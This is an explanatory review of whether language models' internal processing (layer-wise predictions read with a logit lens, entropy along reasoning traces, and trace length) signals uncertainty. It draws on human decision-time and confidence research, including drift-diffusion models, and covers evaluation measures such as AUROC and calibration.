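# Whether computation dynamics inside language models can signal their uncertainty

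## What is uncertainty in a language model, and how is a signal of it judged?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers who study uncertainty in these models look for a measurable way to tell the two apart without knowing the correct answer. Most measures in use come from the output: the answer itself, the probability the model assigned to it, or the model's reply when asked how sure it is. A narrower question is whether the way a model arrives at an answer can also show that the answer is likely to be wrong.

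Psychologists have found that people who take longer over a decision tend to be less confident in it and more often mistaken. A language model has no obvious counterpart to hesitation, because every piece of text it writes goes through the same number of computing stages. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, start from the intuition that different inputs can still take different "amounts" of computation within that fixed number.

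### How a model produces an answer

The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the procedure picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token.

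A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds a correction to that vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and every token, easy or hard, passes through all of them.

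Reasoning models vary the amount of work in another way. Developers train them, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long text before they answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It can run to thousands of tokens. Every token takes the same pass through the layers, but the number of tokens differs from problem to problem. The trace is not necessarily a record of thinking. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that the training rewards the final answer, not the validity of the steps, and that training on traces that make no sense can still improve results. That is one reason to measure a trace's statistics instead of judging its content.

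The layers are harder to observe than the trace, but there is a simple trick. Since each layer only adds to the vector, one can take the vector from a middle layer, skip the remaining layers and apply the final readout at once. This is the logit lens:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

Here h is the vector at the chosen layer, LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies before its normal readout, and W is the unembedding matrix. The result is a next-token distribution for every layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes these distributions as diffuse in the early layers and sharp by the final ones. Sometimes the leading prediction also changes between layers. Hu and colleagues studied capital cities that have a more famous rival, such as Springfield, Illinois, whose rival is Chicago. They found that a mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, leaned towards the famous city in its middle layers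 and towards the correct one later.

The logit lens is not always trustworthy. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers the top "prediction" was often just the input token. In a third model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others: at most layers its average output differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits, where the outputs of a very small and a much larger model of one family differed by 0.0068 bits. Part of the trouble is that layers encode the same features differently, so a readout built for the last layer misreads the earlier ones. Their tuned lens puts a small trained correction, a matrix A and an offset b, in front of the readout at each layer:

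TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to reproduce the model's own final distribution, without using the correct answers. Training therefore does not reward the correction for adding knowledge that the model lacks, which matters if the readings are used as evidence about the model.

### Two kinds of entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

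H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. If one outcome is certain, H is 0. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. If one outcome has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, H is about 0.24 bits. Many papers use the natural logarithm, which multiplies every value by the same constant and changes nothing else.

Token entropy applies this formula to the next token at one position. Answer entropy applies it to the final answers a model gives when it completes the same question, or the same partly finished trace, several times. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures answer entropy from five completions after each step of a trace. If all five end in the same number, the answer entropy is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72 bits, and five different answers give 2.32 bits.

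A model can be uncertain about its next token but not about its final answer, or the reverse. At the start of a sentence, it may give "So" and "Therefore" a probability of one half each, which is one bit of token entropy, although both lead to the same answer. Conversely, once a trace contains the line "the total is 42", the token after "the answer is" is nearly certain, even though fresh attempts at the same problem might end in four different totals.

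Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. Zhao's "entropy trajectory" is a sequence of answer entropies. In *ETR* (2026), a method for training models to reason more briefly, the phrase means the token entropy at each break between steps. ETR's version can be computed from the trace alone, whereas Zhao's uses about 1,500 tokens per question. Grünefeld and colleagues track both the next token and the eventual answer, but they measure the answer differently from Zhao. They let the model finish, then check what probabilities it gave to that finished answer at each earlier point, without resampling.

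### Wording, answers and errors

A model's probability is spread over different tokens partly because the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", for example, all give the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers, group two together if each implies the other, and compute the entropy over the groups. This semantic entropy is a form of answer entropy for free text, and it depends on the grouping. For a question about when a television service launched, the procedure put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the entropy indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any.

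This affects averages over a whole trace even more. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared types of token in five reasoning models. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than ordinary words in all five. When a word was split into several tokens, the later tokens also had higher certainty than the first, presumably because they only complete a spelling. A trace full of formulas can therefore have higher average certainty than a trace full of prose for reasons that have little to do with the answer.

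Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about the answer would not measure error. Farquhar and colleagues try to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Repeated sampling exposes such errors, but not a misconception the model has absorbed from its training data, because then every sample contains the same mistake and the entropy is zero. A model can also be uncertain but correct, as when it gets a problem right in six attempts out of ten and the attempt at hand is one of the six.

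Researchers usually have labels for errors but not for uncertainty, so they test a signal of uncertainty by how well it identifies errors. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) explicitly counts wrong answers as uncertain. This shortcut is workable, but it also counts confident mistakes as uncertain. A signal could therefore do poorly because it measures uncertainty badly, or because the model was confident in many of its wrong answers.

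### The signals and their rivals

Three families of process signal have attracted most of the work.

- The settling layer is the first layer from which the prediction read out of the model stays close to its final prediction; Kim and colleagues call a version of it "prediction depth", and the hope is that late settling marks doubtful answers.
- The entropy trajectory is the sequence of entropy values along one reasoning trace, of either kind, and the hope is that its shape differs between traces that end well and traces that end badly.
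- Trace length is the number of tokens in the trace, which Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, connect with forking tokens, words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which the next-token distribution tends to have high entropy.

A new signal of uncertainty is of little use unless it beats, or usefully adds to, existing measures. The measure that takes the least computation is the probability of the final answer. For a one-letter reply to a multiple-choice question, this is a single number. For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead.

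Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, prompts models for an integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. This method works on models whose internals are inaccessible, but the numbers tend to cluster at certain values. Devic and colleagues found that one reasoning model, Skywork-OR1, used only multiples of five, with many responses at 85 and 95.

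Of the competing signals, agreement among samples takes the most computation. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the underlying method, self-consistency, to raise accuracy. The method samples several traces for one question and takes the most common answer. It assumes that correct traces, even when they differ, agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share of samples that give the most common answer then serves as a confidence score, without generating anything more. But the model has to generate all 40 traces first, so a signal taken from a single trace would be attractive even if it were somewhat worse.

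### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Trace length is a count of tokens rather than a probability, so we can judge it as a signal of uncertainty by checking whether right answers tend to have shorter traces than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the signal separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

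Suppose a model answers five questions, and we treat a shorter trace as a sign that the answer is correct. The three correct answers have traces of 400, 600 and 900 tokens, and the two wrong ones have traces of 800 and 1,500. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the shorter trace in every pair except 900 and 800, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a success. Only the order of the lengths matters, so using their logarithms or measuring them in thousands of tokens would not change the result.

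Over 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Agreement among samples has scored both well above and well below these averages. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports averages between about 0.81 and 0.96 for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on or off. When Zhao took five completions after only the first step of a trace, the share that gave the most common answer scored 0.547.

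### Calibration and coverage

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are correct. Someone who wants to act on that number needs calibration as well as a good ranking. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

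Devic and colleagues give two small cases that show how far ranking and calibration can diverge. In both, a model is right 70% of the time. If it states a confidence of 0.7 for every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead states 0.6 for every right answer and 0.5 for every wrong one, the ranking is perfect but the ECE is high. The confidence is off by 0.4 on the right answers, which are 70% of the total, and by 0.5 on the wrong ones, which are 30%, so the ECE is 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.43.

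Real models show the same conflict in a milder form. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Devic and colleagues compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with a reasoning model trained from it. The reasoning model's stated confidence ranked answers better (AUROC 0.789 against 0.730) but was worse calibrated (ECE 0.141 against 0.042). Some of this conflict comes from the arbitrary choice of scale for confidence. Zhao converted the same token probabilities into confidences with four formulas. All four ranked the answers identically, but their ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.265.

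Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. One can use a set of answers with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts scores, including trace lengths, into success rates. Devic and colleagues note that this would remove the calibration error and leave the AUROC nearly unchanged. Such a curve can't fix a signal that ranks answers badly, so AUROC is the better first test for signals of this kind.

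Accuracy at a given coverage measures how often a system is right when it declines to answer the doubtful questions, which neither of the previous two numbers measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. In the example above, the model is right on three questions out of five, or 60%. If it answers only the two with the shortest traces, coverage is 40% and accuracy is 100%. Accuracy is 67% with the three shortest and 75% with the four shortest, so on small samples it can rise and fall as coverage increases.

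In Zhao's first experiment, on 300 GSM8K problems, the system answered only when the answer entropy never rose by more than a small tolerance from one step to the next. It answered 73.7% of the problems, with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 63.0% on all 300. It declined the other 79, 37 of which the model had got right. Two signals can be compared this way only at the same coverage, meaning the share of problems answered, because almost any sensible signal looks good if the system answers very few.

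### Across problems and within one

All of these measures depend on which answers one compares. On a test that mixes easy and hard problems, for example, traces may be short and mostly right on the easy problems but long and mostly wrong on the hard ones. Trace length will then have a good AUROC because it tracks difficulty, even if, on any single problem, short attempts are no more likely to be right than long ones.

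Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It answers the first correctly nine times, and every response has a score of 1. It answers the second correctly once, and every response has a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, because all ten responses to a question have the same score.

A within-problem comparison compares correct and wrong responses to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the result. Many evaluations cannot do this because they have only one response per question. Collecting many responses per question does not help if they are pooled, because nearly all pairs can still come from different questions. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, which cover two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions, 99.05%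 of all pairs of a correct and a wrong response came from different questions. Their best signal was the logit gap, the difference between the scores of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the response. It ranked 80.1% of the different-question pairs correctly, but only 58.3% of the same-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, which does not reveal the weaker same-question result because so few of the pairs came from the same question.

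With every question weighted equally, the logit gap had an average within-problem AUROC of 0.615, ranging from 0.529 for the weakest of the five models to 0.674 for the strongest. Token entropy, computed over the 20 most likely tokens, had one of 0.532, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

The comparison that matters depends on the decision. Identifying questions a model will probably fail, so that a person or a stronger model can take them, requires a signal that works across problems, and it matters little if that signal works by tracking difficulty. Only within-problem information helps in choosing among ten answers to one question. The claim that a model's processing reveals its uncertainty about a particular attempt also needs within-problem evidence. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining difficulty as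 the share of a reference group of models that fail a problem and confidence as a property of one model and its response.

Within-problem comparison can use only problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This excludes problems that the model gets wrong every time, with the same answer and no sign of doubt. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question could be used. When only these were counted, the chance that the logit gap gave the higher average score to the question with the higher success rate also fell, from 0.740 to 0.666.

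## Why does decision time track confidence in people?

People take longer to say which of two lines is longer when the lines are nearly equal, and they are less confident in their slower answers. *Speed and accuracy in comparative judgments of line length* (Link and Tindall) credits Henmon (1906) with showing that such comparisons get faster as the difference gets easier to see. *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014) traces the link between long decisions and low confidence to Henmon (1911).

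Many researchers have attributed the link between decision time and confidence to difficulty. People take longer on hard comparisons and often get them wrong. If they feel less sure of hard comparisons, they will also tend to feel less sure of slow ones, even if they ignore time. The same explanation could apply to trace length in language models. Kiani and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether decision time affects confidence independently of difficulty.

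Six people watched a field of flickering dots. A share of the dots, ranging from 0 to 51.2%, moved together, up or down, and the rest appeared at random. The smaller this share, the harder the task. Participants answered when they were ready, with a single eye movement to one of two bars. The bar they chose showed which direction they judged the dots were moving, and the point where their eye landed on it showed their confidence. Because one movement reported both, nobody could reconsider their confidence after choosing.

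Stronger motion made people faster, more accurate and more confident. But even at a given strength of motion, slower answers came with lower confidence. Wrong answers took 13% to 65% longer than right ones, depending on the person, and people were more confident in their fast errors than in their slow ones. The pattern held even on trials that repeated the same sequence of dots, so chance differences between displays do not explain it.

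This is only a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, might slow an answer and also make it less accurate. So in a second experiment, with five people, Kiani and colleagues deliberately lengthened some decisions. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they played the preceding frames backwards for 160 milliseconds, which roughly cancelled the evidence the person had just seen. No participant reported noticing anything odd. Answers came 223 milliseconds later on average, and confidence fell, significantly in four of the five people. Accuracy did not measurably change, in an analysis that could have detected a shift of 4.5 percentage points.

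Confidence fell by about as much after the backward frames as after an ordinary delay of the same length. This suggests that the drop came from the extra time, not from the frames also being evidence for the opposite direction. The experiment had only five participants, and the cancellation was approximate because it left the noise in the brain untouched. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that people treat a long decision as a reason for doubt. Whether that doubt is justified depends on how decisions work.

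### Adding up noisy evidence

Most explanations start from a sequential-sampling model. In such models, as Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2026) explain in *dynConfiR*, a person takes noisy samples of evidence again and again and updates a running total until it satisfies a stopping rule. The drift-diffusion model is the standard version for two options. The total, x, starts at 0, midway between a bound at +a, which stands for the correct answer, and a bound at −a, which stands for the wrong one. In each short interval dt, it changes by

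dx = v·dt + s·√dt·ε

where ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer comes in, so easy items have a high drift. The noise s determines how much the total jitters on the way. When x reaches a bound, the person settles on the corresponding answer, and the time this takes is the decision time. Response times measured in an experiment also include the time needed to see the display and to move.

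The chance of reaching the correct bound first is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

and the average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(va/s²). A higher drift makes decisions both faster and more accurate, which is the pattern that Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, describe for stronger stimuli. Bounds further apart make decisions slower but more accurate. Kiani and colleagues fitted a model of this family to their participants' response times alone, and it then predicted how accurate each person would be at each strength of motion.

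Suppose now that every item has the same drift and that the bounds stay where they are. One might expect slow answers to be wrong more often, since the total must have wandered about before reaching a bound. In fact they are not. Take any path that first reaches +a at time t and turn it upside down, and the result is a path that first reaches −a at the same time. With no drift, the two paths would be equally likely. A drift of v multiplies the probability of a path that ends at x at time t by exp(vx/s² − v²t/2s²), whatever route the path took. The part that contains t is the same for both paths and cancels, so

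odds of a correct answer at time t = exp(va/s²) / exp(−va/s²) = exp(2va/s²)

which does not depend on t. With a = 1, s = 1 and v = 0.5, the odds are 2.72 to 1, or 73% correct, for the quickest answers and the slowest alike. As a signal of error, decision time would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### Slowness as a sign of difficulty

Time becomes informative once items differ in difficulty. Suppose half the items have a drift of 0.5 and half a drift of 2, with a and s still at 1, and the person cannot see which is which. The hard items have an accuracy of 0.73 and an average decision time of 0.92, and the easy ones 0.98 and 0.48. For a decision that took time t, the odds that the item was easy are

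odds(easy | t) = cosh(2)/cosh(0.5) · exp(−(2² − 0.5²)·t/2) = 3.34 · exp(−1.875t)

Very quick decisions therefore come mostly from easy items, but the odds that an item is easy fall fast as decision time increases. The expected accuracy is the average of 0.98 for easy items and 0.73 for hard ones, weighted by the probability of each type.

| Decision time | Chance that the item is easy | Expected accuracy |
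|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.75 |

Wrong answers now take longer than right ones, 0.90 against 0.67 on average, because most of them come from hard items. Ranking all the answers by speed gives an AUROC of about 0.61, but the AUROC is still 0.5 among the hard items alone and among the easy items alone. In this model, slowness is a sign of error only because it is a sign of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found a less extreme difference between pooled and within-problem results for the logit gap.

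### Where confidence might come from

Someone who faces a mix of easy and hard items, and can't tell which are which, should therefore be less confident after a long decision. People are less confident after long decisions, but this does not show that they reason this way, because other mechanisms would have the same effect.

Kiani and colleagues think that people use time directly, having learned from experience that reliable evidence leads to quick decisions. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, work out how a Bayesian observer would do this, meaning someone who computes the probability of being right from everything they have observed. In their task, that observer's confidence rises and falls with

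X / (1 − γ + γt)

where X is the evidence for the chosen option and t is the time spent gathering it. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger the more the observer believes that drift varies from trial to trial. If γ is 0, the observer thinks all trials are equally hard and ignores time. If γ is 0.5, a given amount of evidence counts half as much when it took three seconds to gather as when it took one.

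Another possibility is that the bounds move towards each other during a decision, so that people settle for less evidence the longer they have waited. Confidence based on evidence alone would then fall with time. Accuracy would fall too, even if all items were equally hard, because the odds of a correct answer depend on where the bounds stand when the decision ends. With a drift of 0.5, accuracy falls from 73% to 62% as the bounds close from 1 to 0.5. Closing the bounds can be sensible for a person who does not know how hard an item is, because an item that has yielded little evidence after a long wait is probably hard, and more waiting will not help much. Calder-Travis and colleagues describe the evidence that people's bounds close as mixed.

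Race models have two running totals, one for each option, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. The losing total can be anywhere below its threshold at that point, and the closer it is, the more reason there is for doubt. Kiani and colleagues explain their own data with a race model in which confidence depends on both the losing total and the time. In those data, stronger motion raised confidence even among equally fast answers, so time was not the only cue. It would have been if the two totals were exact mirror images, because the losing total would then add no information. Brain recordings in monkeys provide some support. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) found that certain neurons in the parietal cortex carry information about whether a choice is correct shortly before the animal reports it.

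The brain also keeps processing evidence after the choice, since the last few hundred milliseconds of what someone saw have yet to be processed when they press a button. This late evidence usually favours the correct option, so it raises confidence after right answers and lowers it after wrong ones. It can also link confidence to speed even if the brain doesn't use decision time to judge confidence, because on a trial with a high drift the total reaches the bound quickly and then keeps climbing quickly. *Post choice information integration* (Moran et al., 2015) proposes a version in which a second stage of evidence gathering follows the choice, with a confidence bound that closes over time.

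Late evidence may also explain why experiments disagree about confidence in errors. In Kiani and colleagues' experiment, participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger, while other experiments have found the opposite. Calder-Travis and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on when people report their confidence. If people report choice and confidence together, late evidence cannot affect the report, and errors on strong stimuli are quick, which keeps confidence high. If they report confidence afterwards, late evidence contradicts the error, most clearly when the stimulus is strong.

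### Testing the accounts

Because several of these mechanisms could operate at once, researchers fit models with and without each one and compare the fits. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* (Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch, 2024) does this for the direct effect of time, using data from 84 people in four earlier experiments. All its models include late evidence. In the main comparison, confidence also depends on "visibility", a second running total that reflects how clear the stimulus is, regardless of which option it favours. In one model, confidence is a weighted sum of evidence and visibility. The other divides that sum by t^λ, where t is the time taken, so the two models are identical when λ is 0.

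Hellmann and colleagues scored the fits with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters. The Bayes factor in the table shows how strongly the scores support the model that includes time. A value of 1 would favour neither model.

| Task | People | Average BIC advantage of the model with time | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly shown stripes, horizontal or vertical | 16 | 95.6 | 950 |
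| Moving dots, left or right | 42 | 42.5 | 930 |
| Faint stripes, tilted left or right | 20 | 39.1 | 1.97 |
| Two lines of different length | 6 | 1,366.2 | 3.73 |

The evidence for a direct effect of time is very strong in two experiments, moderate in the line task and almost absent for the faint stripes, where a model without time fitted nine of the 20 people best. The evidence also depends on whether the models include visibility. When Hellmann and colleagues left visibility out of both models, the Bayes factor was about 4.6 in two experiments and slightly below 1 in the other two. They suspect that a model without visibility fits too poorly to reveal the effect of time. That is plausible, since only the model with visibility fitted acceptably in their earlier comparison (2023), but it means that the case for an effect of time depends partly on the case for including visibility.

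In the experiment with briefly shown stripes, confidence and response time were only weakly related, yet the model that included time fitted all 16 people best. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that people ignore time when they judge their confidence.

Calder-Travis and colleagues analysed data from 48 people who judged which of two flickering arrays contained more dots. They kept the difficulty as constant as they could, with an average difference of 90 dots on every trial. In half of the blocks, participants answered when they were ready. In the other half, they had to wait until the display disappeared, at a time they could not control. Participants were less confident when they took longer to answer, but only in the blocks where they chose when to respond. In the other blocks, confidence had no reliable relation to response time.

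The experiment also tested a less obvious consequence of a bound. If people stop when their total reaches a certain level, the total is always the same when they stop. The evidence they saw before stopping should therefore matter little for confidence once decision time is known. Late evidence should matter more. The results agreed with both predictions.

The researchers then compared ten versions of the drift-diffusion model, all with late evidence. The versions differed in whether the drift varied between trials, whether the bounds closed, and how confidence depended on time. The four best all included a Bayesian penalty for time whose strength was allowed to be wrong for the task. In an analysis that allowed different people to follow different models, the simplest of the four, with a constant drift and fixed bounds, described an estimated 77% of the population. The next best model described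 about 8%.

With a constant drift and fixed bounds, slow answers are just as accurate as fast ones, so there is no reason to penalize them. Calder-Travis and colleagues conclude that people reduce their confidence for elapsed time more than they should. This conclusion may be too harsh, because when participants chose when to answer, their wrong answers were slower than their right ones, which a constant drift and fixed bounds would not produce. Variation in how well people processed the displays could explain the difference, as could closing bounds. Such variation would justify some penalty, but closing bounds would not, because late answers would already rest on less evidence. Versions with both a penalty and a varying drift predicted new data nearly as well as the simplest one, and the 77% comes from a criterion that tends to favour simple models. The experiment therefore gives stronger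 evidence that people penalize time than that they are wrong to do so.

### When quick answers are worse

The drift-diffusion model can also produce fast errors. Suppose a person leans towards one answer before seeing the item, and this hunch is right half of the time. The total starts at +0.5 when the hunch is right and at −0.5 when it is wrong. With a drift of 0.5 and bounds at +1 and −1, 84% of wrong answers start near the wrong bound, while 66% of right answers start near the right one. Wrong answers therefore cover the short distance more often and are faster on average. Time pressure strengthens this effect, because people in a hurry move their bounds inward, and the same head start then covers more of the distance. Calder-Travis and colleagues note that the model needs both a varying starting point and a varying drift to explain why errors are faster than correct answers in some experiments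 and slower in others.

Noise can also make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) used moving dots whose strength of motion varied from frame to frame around an unchanged average. Three people and a monkey decided faster with these displays than with ordinary ones, particularly when the motion was weak, but their accuracy hardly changed. In a separate test, the same three people also gave higher confidence ratings with the varying displays. A second monkey could take a small but certain reward instead of betting on its choice, and it did so less often with the varying displays.

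The displays in the human confidence test lasted a fixed 200 milliseconds, so the higher ratings cannot simply reflect quicker responses. Zylberberg and colleagues attribute them to the running total, which noise quickly carries to levels that normally indicate strong evidence. The worked example shows that this could badly mislead someone who relied on decision time. Doubling s² for the hard items cuts their average decision time from 0.92 to 0.49, practically the same as for the easy items, but their accuracy falls to 62%, compared with 98% for the easy items.

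Instructions can reverse the relation between time and confidence. People who are told to be accurate take longer than people who are told to be fast, but they are right more often and feel more confident. In the model, they move their bounds outward, so they gather more evidence before they answer. Moving the bounds from 1 to 1.5 raises the average time on hard items from 0.92 to 1.91 and accuracy on them from 73% to 82%. Under either instruction, people are still less confident in their slower answers. Vickers, Smith and colleagues (1985), in *Experimental paradigms emphasising state or process limitations*, also found that confidence relates to time differently across conditions than within one. So a long decision is a reason for doubt only in comparison with other decisions made under the same stopping rule, because a cautious person's average answer may be slower than a hasty person's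 slowest and still be more reliable.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simple judgments about dots, stripes and lines. Kiani and colleagues limit their conclusion to perceptual decisions lasting up to a few seconds and leave open whether it holds for longer, more complex ones. In *How Sure is the Driver?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) raise the same question about everyday decisions. They asked 17 people in a driving simulator to rate their confidence after left turns across oncoming traffic.

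### What makes time informative

Decision time can signal uncertainty in this way only under two conditions. The first is that the items differ in difficulty and the observer does not already know how hard each one is. Closing bounds are an exception because they make late answers less accurate even when all items are equally hard, although closing the bounds makes most sense when difficulty is unknown.

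The other condition is that people's stopping time depends on the evidence. When Link and Tindall removed this dependence by setting a deadline for judgments of line length, response time stayed the same however hard the comparison was, though people still made more errors when the lines were closer in length. A language model's fixed number of layers similarly keeps difficulty from affecting the time it takes to produce a token. When Calder-Travis and colleagues had a computer set how long the display lasted, wrong answers even came faster than right ones, because a longer display gave people more evidence.

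## What could stand for decision time in a language model, and does it behave like human time?

The depth at which a language model's prediction settles and the length of its reasoning trace could each stand for decision time. In people, decision time is informative when items differ in difficulty in a way the observer cannot see, and when the evidence determines when the decision ends. Any test that mixes easy and hard questions meets the first condition, but whether a model meets the second depends on which measure is used.

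### Layers run to the end

In the drift-diffusion model, the running total x tracks the odds of being right. For an item with drift v, the log of those odds is 2vx/s². A lens gives something similar for each layer of a language model. Hu and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer over a rival,

Δ(ℓ) = log p_ℓ(correct) − log p_ℓ(rival)

where p_ℓ is the probability read out at layer ℓ. These log-odds rise and fall with depth much as x does over time.

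Unlike a person weighing noisy evidence, a model computes the same values at every layer when given the same input, so it has no noise to average out. An ordinary model also runs every layer no matter how far ahead one answer is, though engineers can add a rule that lets easy tokens exit early. Researchers can measure the settling layer only afterwards, because they have to compare the earlier layers' predictions with the final one, using a lens and threshold they choose.

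The drift-diffusion model gives a reason to expect little from such a measurement. Suppose evidence builds up for a fixed time, after which the person picks whichever option is ahead. As with the mirrored paths in the previous section, the drift affects a path's probability only through its end point and duration. Once an observer knows the final total, learning when the winning option took the lead adds no information about the drift. If layers worked this way, the settling layer would add no information beyond the final probability. It can add some only if layers do more than collect repeated samples of one kind of evidence, for example if late layers correct a mistake that early ones regularly make. The test of a layer measure is therefore whether it predicts anything that the final layer does not.

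### Traces end by a learned rule

A reasoning trace accumulates text. Each token becomes input for all later ones, so an intermediate result, right or wrong, can affect everything after it. One can turn this into a running total by measuring, at each point, how probable each answer would be if the model had to stop there. Noise comes from the random choice of tokens. Unlike a pass through the layers, the trace can end earlier or later depending on how the reasoning is going, because the model produces the marker that closes it, with a probability that depends on the text so far.

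The second condition therefore holds in part. But training, not a bound on evidence, determines when the closing marker becomes likely, and rewarding correct answers does not necessarily tie that moment to the chance of being right. People can also adjust the stopping rule from outside the model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how providers sell reasoning effort as a setting. OpenAI's reasoning models accept levels from none to max, Google's Gemini has a "thinking level", and GPT-5 sends some requests to a fast model and others to a deeper one. A long trace may reflect a hard problem or a high setting, just as a person may answer slowly because the experimenter asked for care. If a token budget cuts the trace off, its length equals the budget.

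| | Person judging dots | Layers of one pass | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of time | Seconds | Layers | Tokens |
| Running total | Evidence for one option over the other | Log-odds of one answer over another, read with a lens | Probability of each answer if the model had to stop there |
| Noise | In the display and the brain | None for a given input | Random choice of tokens |
| What ends it | The total reaches a bound | The last layer | A closing marker or the token budget |

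Despite these differences, the quantities could still behave alike. For example, the settling layer could come late on the items that slow people down. Researchers have looked for such correspondences in both layers and traces.

### Layers and human processing

Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. Their human data came from people who typed the names of capitals, chose between two cities, sorted animals into categories with a mouse, judged syllogisms or identified objects in distorted images. Besides accuracy and response time, the data for some tasks included finer signs of hesitation, such as backspace presses and detours in the mouse's path. A sixth task, about gender stereotypes, had no human data.

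Two of their measures describe competition between answers. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead of its rival. "Change of mind" is the rival's largest lead minus any lead it still has at the final layer. If Δ, the correct answer's lead, falls to −2 in the middle layers and ends at +3, the change of mind is 2. If Δ never falls below zero, the change of mind is 0. Both measures were generally higher on items with a tempting wrong answer, such as calling a whale a fish, although change of mind did not follow this pattern for syllogisms and gender stereotypes. Time to decision was lowest in the largest models, and change of mind was highest in mid-sized ones.

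The researchers then tried to predict the human data. Their baseline was demanding because it already included the final layer's entropy, the correct answer's rank, log probability and lead over the rival answer, and all interactions between these measures. Adding a single measure of the layer dynamics still improved the prediction for many combinations of model, task and human measure. Results were similar with a baseline taken from the middle layer. In many other combinations, the layer measures explained almost none of the variation. Some item sets were also small, with 42 capitals and 19 animals.

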